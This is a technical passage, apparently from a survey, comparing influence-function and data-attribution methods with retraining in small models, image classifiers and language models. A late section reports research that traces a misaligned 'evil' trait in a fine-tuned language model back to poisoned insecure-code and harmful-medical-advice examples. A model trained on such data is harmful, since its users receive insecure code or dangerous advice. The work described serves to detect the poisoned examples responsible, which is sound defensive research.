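Here $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ are the probabilities of the two peaks, $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on point $i$ within peak $U$, and $\mu_{f,U}$ is the average of the measured behaviour there. Lee and colleagues use the loss on another example as the behaviour. The second part is largest when the peaks are equally probable, and for points whose average loss differs most between the peaks.

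In the third model, the part within the peaks is about 0.01, like the influence score. The total depends on the temperature. These figures are for the version without localisation and treat each peak as narrow:

| Inverse temperature | Probability of the left peak before removal | Bayesian estimate | Exact shift in the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 99.97% | 0.02 | 2.0 |

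At the higher temperature ($\beta=10$), both peaks have substantial probability, and the estimate captures most of the shift. At the lower temperature, almost all the probability is on the left before the removal and on the right afterwards. The probability moves across when the first point has lost about half its weight, and the covariance at full weight barely reflects this. With localisation strong enough to exclude the right peak, the estimate is about 0.01 at either temperature. This localised estimate is the better guide to how the current model would respond to further training.

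### Experiments with the Bayesian method

To estimate the covariance in a network, Kreer and colleagues start at the trained parameters and take many small gradient steps with added random noise, while the localising term pulls the parameters back towards their trained values. At each step, they record the loss on every training example and query of interest, then use the covariance of these losses as the estimate.

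Kreer and colleagues tested the local Bayesian method on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They calculated the method's linear datamodelling score by retraining the classifier on 100 random subsets and measuring the loss on 10,000 test images. The method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation that builds the inverse Hessian from small factors for each layer. It did slightly better than EK-FAC when there were fewer training images to attribute to, and slightly worse when there were more. Both methods consistently beat TRAK and the plain inner product of gradients, though Kreer and colleagues ran TRAK on a single model instead of averaging over several.

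The results varied considerably across five random seeds. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the test is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual examples. They also caution that the small advantage on small datasets may come from errors in EK-FAC rather than from the extra information about the shape of the loss.

The method did worse on a language model. They fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a small open model, on random halves of 4,096 passages from Wikipedia:

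| Method | Average rank correlation with retraining | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Local Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian figure is the best result from a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling well and choosing settings for language models, and they expect better samplers to close it. The results so far don't show whether they are right.

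The method's main practical advantage is speed on large models when there are few queries. On the largest Pythia model timed, with 2.8 billion parameters, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries. On the image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times faster. The scores on the large models weren't tested by retraining, which would have taken too much compute, so the speed comparison doesn't show that they are accurate.

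The two methods sometimes disagree about the sign of an effect. For one picture of a lemon, the Bayesian method rated pictures of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC rated them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest both could be right, because oranges may help the model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. A wider posterior would pick up the more general effect. They haven't yet tested this explanation by varying the settings.

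Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal in a two-layer linear network, a larger version of the model with slope $ab$. They trained it to list the features of various animals and plants. The network learns to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early in training, the dog example lowers the loss on the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when the network is learning to separate mammals from birds, the dog example raises the loss on the sparrow. They found this pattern with the local Bayesian estimate, with an analytical formula, and by retraining the network without the dog.

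They then removed examples only during short periods of training. The losses changed most when the removal coincided with the peak in the Bayesian estimate. A score computed on the finished network can't measure these changes, even if it correctly describes how the finished network would respond to further training.

### The distribution of trained models

The Bayesian method replaces a trained network with a posterior that does not come from actual training. Training itself also produces a distribution of models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this distribution instead, and define a point's influence as how the distribution changes when the point is removed from the training data.

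There are several ways to measure that difference, and they can rank training points differently. In a small regression with one input, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point changed the average prediction for a query the most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. This other point ranked highest by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

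To predict these changes without retraining, they differentiate through the training run, a method known as unrolled differentiation. Let $r_t$ be the estimated shift in the parameters after $t$ steps from removing point $i$. If every step uses the whole dataset and has size $\eta$, the shift follows the rule

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\eta\,g_i(\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian at the current parameters. Each step adds a push from the missing point, while the curvature pulls the parameters back. If the Hessian is constant and invertible, the two balance when $r=H^{-1}g_i$, which is the influence score.

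Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that a similar result holds for stochastic gradient descent on losses that aren't convex. If training converges to local minima, the unrolled shift approaches

$$H^+g_i+\text{a component in directions without curvature}.$$

The second component depends on the path that training took and may never settle. The proof requires smooth losses, bounded parameters and shifts, and step sizes that decrease at a suitable rate. Training must also converge to its minima fast enough, and the nonzero curvatures must stay above some positive value. The removed point's gradient must have no component in any direction with zero curvature at the minimum. The result doesn't cover runs that end at a saddle point, where the shift diverges.

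The valley meets the conditions on the shape of the minimum. The gradient of each point's loss is perpendicular to the valley, and the curvature in that direction is at least 2. A shift along the valley doesn't change the product to first order, so the unrolled estimate for the product converges to the linear regression score of $-0.24$. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant in this model, so the starting point determines the refit. A run that ended at $(1,1)$ would have ended at $(0.79,0.79)$ without the first training point.

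The quartic model violates the condition on the gradient because its only direction has no curvature at the minimum and the removed point's gradient is nonzero in that direction. After a long training time $s$ (the step size times the number of steps), the unrolled shift is about $0.4\,\varepsilon s$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the shift passes the true effect of 0.1 at around $s=250$ and keeps growing.

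Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions had a correlation of about 90%. The gradient of the network's prediction had almost no component in the directions without curvature, so ignoring those directions made little difference, as in the valley. One network trained on a small dataset isn't enough to show how often that holds.

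They also prove a result for an idealised distribution of trained models, with density proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, as $\beta$ goes to infinity. Suppose we shift each sample from this distribution slightly, to get samples from the distribution with slightly less weight on point $i$. For a small enough change in weight, no other smooth rule for the shifts does better than influence scores. The theorem requires the removed point's loss to be the same at every global minimum. The third model meets this condition because it has only one global minimum, but the theorem doesn't cover removing the first point completely, because the global minimum jumps to the other side once that point's weight falls below one half.

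### Runs that change minimum

Influence scores estimate how each trained model moves within its own valley, so they miss changes in how many runs end in each valley. Suppose we train the third model from starting points spread evenly between $-2$ and 2. Removing the first training point moves each minimum by 0.01, but it also moves the top of the hump, so 0.5% of the starts lead to the right-hand minimum instead of the left-hand one.

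Those few runs move by about 2, which adds another 0.01 to the average. The average final parameter therefore rises by 0.02, and shifting each model by its influence score accounts for only half of that, even though the score is almost exactly right for 99.5% of starts.

An effect this small is hard to detect by retraining. The final parameters are near $-1$ or 1 in roughly equal numbers, so their standard deviation is about 1. With separate random starts for each dataset, we would need about 20,000 runs on each before the difference in averages was twice its standard error. If we used the same starts for both datasets, about 200 would be enough.

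Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this kind of noise to explain reports that influence functions can't predict the effect of removing a single point from a network. On the concrete data, predictions from unrolled differentiation were almost uncorrelated with the results of individual retraining runs. When they averaged over hundreds of random seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual averages approached 90%. Runs on the full and reduced datasets used independent seeds, so the agreement didn't depend on matching the starting points.

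Changes in the variance of a network's output between training runs are harder to predict than changes in the average output. Removing MNIST images selected with influence functions did reduce this variance when the network was retrained. But when Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared methods on random subsets of the training data, only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance well.

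## Which of these lessons hold in neural networks?

In 2022, Bae and colleagues compared the influence scores of single training points with the results of retraining. The correlation was 0.999 in a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, but only 0.03 in a small neural network. The first papers to examine this gap date from 2020 to 2023. Newer experiments have closed part of it by computing the score differently and defining retraining more carefully.

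### Agreement with retraining

For a few years, the main evidence that influence scores worked in networks was Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 on one small convolutional network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the scores also worked in other networks. They started with a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, with a single hidden layer of five units, which classified iris flowers by their measurements. After training it to convergence, they removed one flower at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps from the converged parameters. For the most influential sixth of the training points, they compared the influence scores with the measured effects on the test flower with the highest loss.

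With weight decay, the usual name for an L2 penalty in neural networks, the rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, so the experiment used damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Bae and colleagues later found that, on handwritten digits, stronger weight decay reduced every source of error they measured. These results confirm that a penalty makes scores more accurate in small networks, as it does in logistic regression.

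To find out where the rest of the gap comes from, Bae and colleagues moved from full retraining to the influence score in five steps:

1. Start the retraining from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones (the warm-start gap).
2. Penalise movement away from the trained parameters, which is what damping does (the proximity gap).
3. Replace the training loss with one that the trained parameters already minimise (the non-convergence gap).
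4. Replace the refitted model with its first-order estimate (the linearization error).
5. Approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient instead of computing it exactly (the solver error).

The result of the first three steps is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the parameter vector that minimises

$$\sum_j D_j(\theta)-\ell_i(\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,$$

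where $\hat\theta$ now stands for the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they are at a minimum. (Bae and colleagues average over the training points, which only changes the scale of $\lambda$.) If $z$ is the network's output on point $j$ at $\theta$, $\hat z$ its output at $\hat\theta$, and $L_j$ the loss as a function of that output, then

$$D_j(\theta)=L_j(z)-L_j(\hat z)-\nabla L_j(\hat z)^\top(z-\hat z).$$

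This is the Bregman divergence, the change in loss minus its linear approximation at the old output. When the loss is half the squared error, the divergence is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions, so it doesn't depend on the targets. The first term of the PBRF therefore keeps the network's outputs on the training data close to what they were. The second term increases the loss on the removed point, and the third is the damping.

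The sample mean shows why the third step matters. Suppose training on the same five values (1, 2, 3, 4 and 10) stopped at 3, before reaching their mean of 4. Removing the 10 and then training to the end moves the parameter from 3 to 2.5, a change of $-0.5$. Training to the end with the 10 included would have moved it to 4, so the removal itself made a difference of $-1.5$. The PBRF without damping gives $-1.75$ and the influence score gives $-1.4$. An analyst who compared the score with the raw change of $-0.5$ would think it nearly three times too large, although most of the discrepancy comes from the unfinished training.

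Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training points, one at a time, from networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. This table gives the rank correlations between the scores and three versions of the change in test loss. The last four networks are convolutional:

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
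| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG-13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 points, a correlation has to be about 0.45 in size before we can tell it from zero. None of the correlations in the first column comes close. In the second column only two do, and one of them has the wrong sign.

The first three steps made little difference in the penalised logistic regressions, but they accounted for most of the gap in every network tested, including an autoencoder and a two-layer transformer. The transformer was trained for only ten epochs (passes through the data), and unfinished training accounted for the largest part of its gap.

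Some of these failures also appeared in the small models. In the loss with two minima, the result of retraining depended on where it started. In the valley of equal solutions, damping changed what the influence function estimated. Koh and Liang reported that one way of approximating the inverse Hessian was more accurate than another, and Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used different damping for the two. The small models could not show the effects of solver error or unfinished training, because we fit them exactly.

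When a model is strongly convex and we solve it exactly, the only remaining error comes from linearization. That error was small in these networks, but a random sample of 20 points would probably miss a rare high-leverage point, as with the logistic regressions. None of these experiments measured leverage in a network, so the lesson that influence scores fail for high-leverage points remains untested in networks.

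The close match with the PBRF is partly by design. Wei and colleagues object that its unusual objective is tailored to resemble influence functions. Bae and colleagues reply in effect that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require the result of retraining, and they show that the PBRF works for that purpose. Someone who wants to know what deleting a record would do still needs the result of retraining. For a network retrained from scratch, these experiments contradict the lesson that the usual score approximates the effect of removal.

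### Further training from the finished model

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues argued that scores can predict the effects of further training, but only for a limited number of steps. They first proved that, as in the two-minimum model, the score can predict how a stationary point moves even if the loss isn't convex, provided the Hessian there is invertible. But retraining isn't guaranteed to end at that point.

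They then compared training runs that differed only in the weight on a few training points. In theory, the distance between two such runs can grow exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. They saw this growth when they gave extra weight to 16 training points while training BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and a ResNet to classify photographs. Each pair of runs used the same data order, so random shuffling can't explain the divergence.

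In a strongly convex model, the curvature is positive, so with a small enough step size each training step shrinks any difference that earlier steps created. If the curvature is $-1$ and the step size is 0.01, each step instead enlarges the difference by 1%, which multiplies it by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. In the ResNet, the most negative curvature was about $-5$, far too negative for ordinary regularisation of around 0.0001 to cancel.

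Schioppa and colleagues tested how long the scores stay useful by lowering the weight of 32 training points, one at a time, and continuing to train. They compared the changes in loss on 16 test points with scores computed at the start. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily.

One proposal is to use the scores for short corrections instead. When the model misclassifies an example, one can find the 50 training examples that most support the wrong answer, give them the misclassified example's correct label, and train on them for up to 50 steps. For BERT, this fixed mistakes much more reliably than relabelling random examples with the same predicted label. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%.

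Wei and colleagues (2024, revised November 2025) ran their further-training tests on small networks with four tabular datasets, a ResNet with photographs and BERT with film reviews. They removed 50 or 100 training points in each case. Averaging over random orders of the data brought the results closer to the estimates, and 10 or 20 orders gave most of the improvement.

The exact Hessian gave consistently worse estimates than the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute that omits the part of the curvature that can be negative. This fits the one-parameter example in which training stopped early and the score had the wrong sign.

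In the example with points A and B, the gradient inner product was right for one step and the inverse Hessian was right for complete refitting. This lesson holds in a weaker form in the networks. Inner products lost accuracy over time, but inverse-Hessian estimates didn't become as accurate as the inner products had been at their best, at least within the training that Wei and colleagues ran.

### Differentiating through a whole training run

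*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the weights on the training points completely determine the final model. Instead of using the inverse Hessian, it works backwards through every training step to calculate the metagradient, which is the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to those weights. One metagradient for a query is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026).

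This makes the test on a network much more like the tests on small models. The derivative is exact and the refit is unique, so any remaining error comes from the straight-line extrapolation.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the predicted and actual losses on each query. When they removed 1% of the data, the average rank correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on photographs and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The better existing method reached 0.25 on the ResNet-9, and the existing methods did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. The predictions also had the right size, while those from TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by at least a factor of ten.

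These results confirm that a first-order estimate can be accurate in a network when the derivative is exact, the removal is small and the random seed stays the same. The tests used random subsets, as most such tests do, so they show little about single points with unusually large effects.

The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data's weights change the derivative only slightly. Standard training often isn't smooth, and making it smooth can take work. One workaround is to start the calculation after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the effect of the earliest data. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so the method is fast for one query but impractical for many.

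### Long runs and random seeds

Training a language model from scratch is harder to differentiate through. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to GPT-2-style models that learned arithmetic from a mix of web text and synthetic problems. The test problems required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never appeared in training.

For a model with 86 million parameters, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. Over the run's 30,518 steps, that growth multiplies it by between $10^{53}$ and $10^{66}$, while the usual 32-bit format can only hold numbers up to about $10^{38}$. The scores for 44.7% of the training blocks were not finite. Capping the metagradient's size made every score finite, but the correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. Each run used 12 subsets, too few to distinguish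 these correlations from zero.

The method worked over short stretches of training. In a larger model, with 152 million parameters, it was tested at four stages of training, each time attributing only the next 100 steps. The median correlation with retraining was at least 0.86 at every stage and at least 0.99 at three of them. In the smaller model, extending the stretch to 400 steps reduced the correlation to $-0.08$, but the batch size also changed, so the length may not be the only cause.

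The first-order estimate can stay accurate through a complete training run, as it did for Gemma-2B and the ResNet-9, so Schioppa and colleagues' time limit isn't the same for every model. How long the estimate stays accurate seems to depend on how smoothly the model trains, which we can't learn from a convex example.

Random seeds cause a different problem. Ilyas and Engstrom split the squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

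$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb E[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f),$$

where $f$ is the outcome of one retraining run. A better method can reduce the first part, but nothing based on the data alone can reduce the second. If the random variation between runs has three times the standard deviation of the effects we want to predict, even a perfect prediction of the average outcome has a correlation of only 0.32 with individual runs. This agrees with the concrete-strength experiment of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, where averaging over hundreds of seeds revealed effects that single runs had hidden.

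Fixing the seed removes the noise, but the resulting score applies to only one run. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of text with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the correlations between the rankings ranged from $-0.01$ to 0.09. Even if the correlation between any two runs were 0.09, we would need to average the scores from about 43 runs to get a correlation of 0.9 with the average over all possible runs. An accurate score for one network may therefore be almost useless for predicting the same text's effect on another network with the same design.

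Broad types of data were more consistent across runs than single examples. In every run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented among the most influential blocks, relative to their share of the data. Studying a strongly convex model would not reveal this difference, because every run ends at the same parameters.

### The number of parameters and the size of the group

In linear regression, adding parameters raises the average leverage and makes scores less accurate. Basu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their flower classifiers. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and scores were also much less accurate in networks with eight layers. They could compute the exact Hessian in these networks, so a poor Hessian approximation was not the main cause of the lower accuracy.

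Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error fell as they widened a network, since wide networks behave more like linear models. They saw no strong relationship with depth. The two studies measured different things, as Basu and colleagues compared scores with the outcome of retraining while Bae and colleagues isolated one part of the gap. Still, together with the high correlation for Gemma-2B, this contradicts any simple rule that more parameters make scores worse. (The theory of TRAK doesn't settle the matter either, because its theorems require fewer parameters than training points.)

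The lesson about groups has clearer support, since the estimate also gets worse in networks as the group grows. Ilyas and Engstrom's correlations fell as they removed more of the data (up to 20%), even though they had the exact derivative. In Bae and colleagues' digit classifier, the linearization error rose sharply with the share of data removed, and the warm-start gap rose too.

Whether points mask each other in networks, as the two copies of $(6,0)$ did, is harder to say. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues provide one suggestive case. The individual scores of the worked examples averaged close to zero, with large helpful and harmful scores nearly cancelling, so the sum would suggest that the group hardly matters. They then deleted whole types of data, an eighth of the blocks each time, and trained for eight epochs:

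| Deleted data | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Simple arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Verbal explanations | 144 |

Masking would produce this pattern if the remaining worked examples could substitute for any one that was removed. But the scores covered 100 steps and the deletions lasted much longer, so the difference in training time could also explain it. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so deleting them removed practice with the format as well as with arithmetic. Masking is therefore untested in networks, as is the adaptive greedy selection that dealt with it in linear regression.

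### Do high scores pick out relevant data?

In the hospital example, the children whose records had misled the model had the highest scores. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores can find the responsible data in a language model's training text. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one GPT-2-type model on all the text and another on only the sentences that lacked the property.

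They kept only the queries that the first model answered correctly and the second didn't, since the first model had probably learned those answers from the missing sentences. For each query, they ranked a sample of about five million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property. They repeated this for models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

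For grammar, each query was a pair of sentences, only one of them correct, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Training sentences were ranked by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The filtering worked best in the larger models. When the relevant sentences were missing, the largest model's accuracy on words such as "anymore", which need a negation, fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

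Facts were harder to isolate. The queries were relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and the models were trained on either a general collection of text or Wikipedia. Even after filtering, accuracy on facts that the text supported fell by less than four percentage points. Only 52 facts from the general text and 261 from Wikipedia met the conditions for a query.

They compared three ways of approximating the score. GradSim uses no Hessian and just compares gradients. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC is a simpler version of EK-FAC. As a baseline they used BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query. The table shows the models trained on the most text:

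| Property | Best share of the top ten, influence scores | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% | lower |
| Words that need a negation | at most 51% | lower |
| Restrictions on forming questions | at most 51% | about the same |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

K-FAC was best for all four kinds of grammar, TrackStar was best for facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. Correcting for curvature therefore helped in these networks, as it did in the logistic regression on handwritten 1s and 7s. The keyword search was at a disadvantage on facts because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the answer, so it ranked any sentence that mentioned the answer highly. It did much better when it used the correct sentence alone for ranking.

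Many of the top-ranked sentences without the property were still related to the query. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten for facts in Wikipedia, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris without France.

We can't tell from these counts whether the related sentences were mistakes. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove the top-ranked sentences and retrain, so a sentence without the property may have had a large removal effect. They also scored only one training run for each setting, and the *MathaMAGICal* experiments suggest that another run could rank individual sentences very differently. The results from Sindlinger and colleagues confirm a weaker form of the claim that high scores point to responsible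 data. The scores often find something relevant, but they can miss the most direct evidence, which a keyword search found every time for reflexive pronouns.

### Changing the measured behaviour

For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation, Sindlinger and colleagues got good results only when they compared the correct sentence with the incorrect one. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough, because that influence includes everything that makes the sentence more likely. For the other constructions and for facts, the two rankings were similar.

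*Concept Influence* (2026) takes this further and replaces the loss on the query with a concept inside the network. The method first finds a direction $v$ in the network's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, for example by training a linear classifier on them. If $f_v$ is the strength of the activation along that direction on a query, the score becomes

$$\nabla f_v^\top H^{-1}g_i.$$

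Only the measured behaviour has changed, so everything the small models showed about the inverse Hessian still applies.

*Concept Influence* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, on four datasets that mixed normal examples with bad ones, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. Such training can make a model behave worse in general, and the researchers looked for the examples responsible for a trait they called "evil". They report that concept scores separated bad examples from normal ones better than the usual scores did on all four datasets. For one query that happened to mention legal terms and tax, the usual scores favoured text about those topics, while the concept scores favoured text about crime and historical oppression.

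They also retrained on the examples that the methods selected. Another language model, used as a judge, rated about 1% of the model's behaviour as evil after training on the full set of insecure code, and about 10% after training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples. This tests the combined effect of a group, so it doesn't show that the individual scores were accurate.

Two simpler methods, which use the model's activations without computing gradients, ran more than 20 times faster and often did about as well as the usual influence scores. They were less reliable when the fine-tuning data differed a lot from the queries.

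These results, along with Li and colleagues' experiment on poisoned science questions, confirm that the choice of behaviour matters in networks. In that experiment, the choice determined whether the method was useful.

### Outliers and normalised gradients

In logistic regression, a few badly fitted training images topped the lists for thousands of queries. The language-model experiments here don't show how serious this problem is in networks, because Sindlinger and colleagues divided every gradient by its length and didn't report a comparison without that step.

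Normalising also introduced a bias. Of the sentences ranked in the top ten for facts in Wikipedia, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation, because a single name makes up a large part of a short sentence and therefore of its gradient. Dividing by the gradient's length gives a fragment as much weight as a sentence that the model learned a lot from.

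Normalised scores are also worse at estimating the size of effects. Wei and colleagues found that plain inner products of gradients generally matched the results of further training more closely than cosine similarities, which normalise both gradients. This agrees with the earlier argument about RelatIF, that dividing by the size of a point's effect leaves a measure of direction. Normalising may make a list of examples more readable, but keeping the gradients' lengths is better for predicting the effect of removing those examples.
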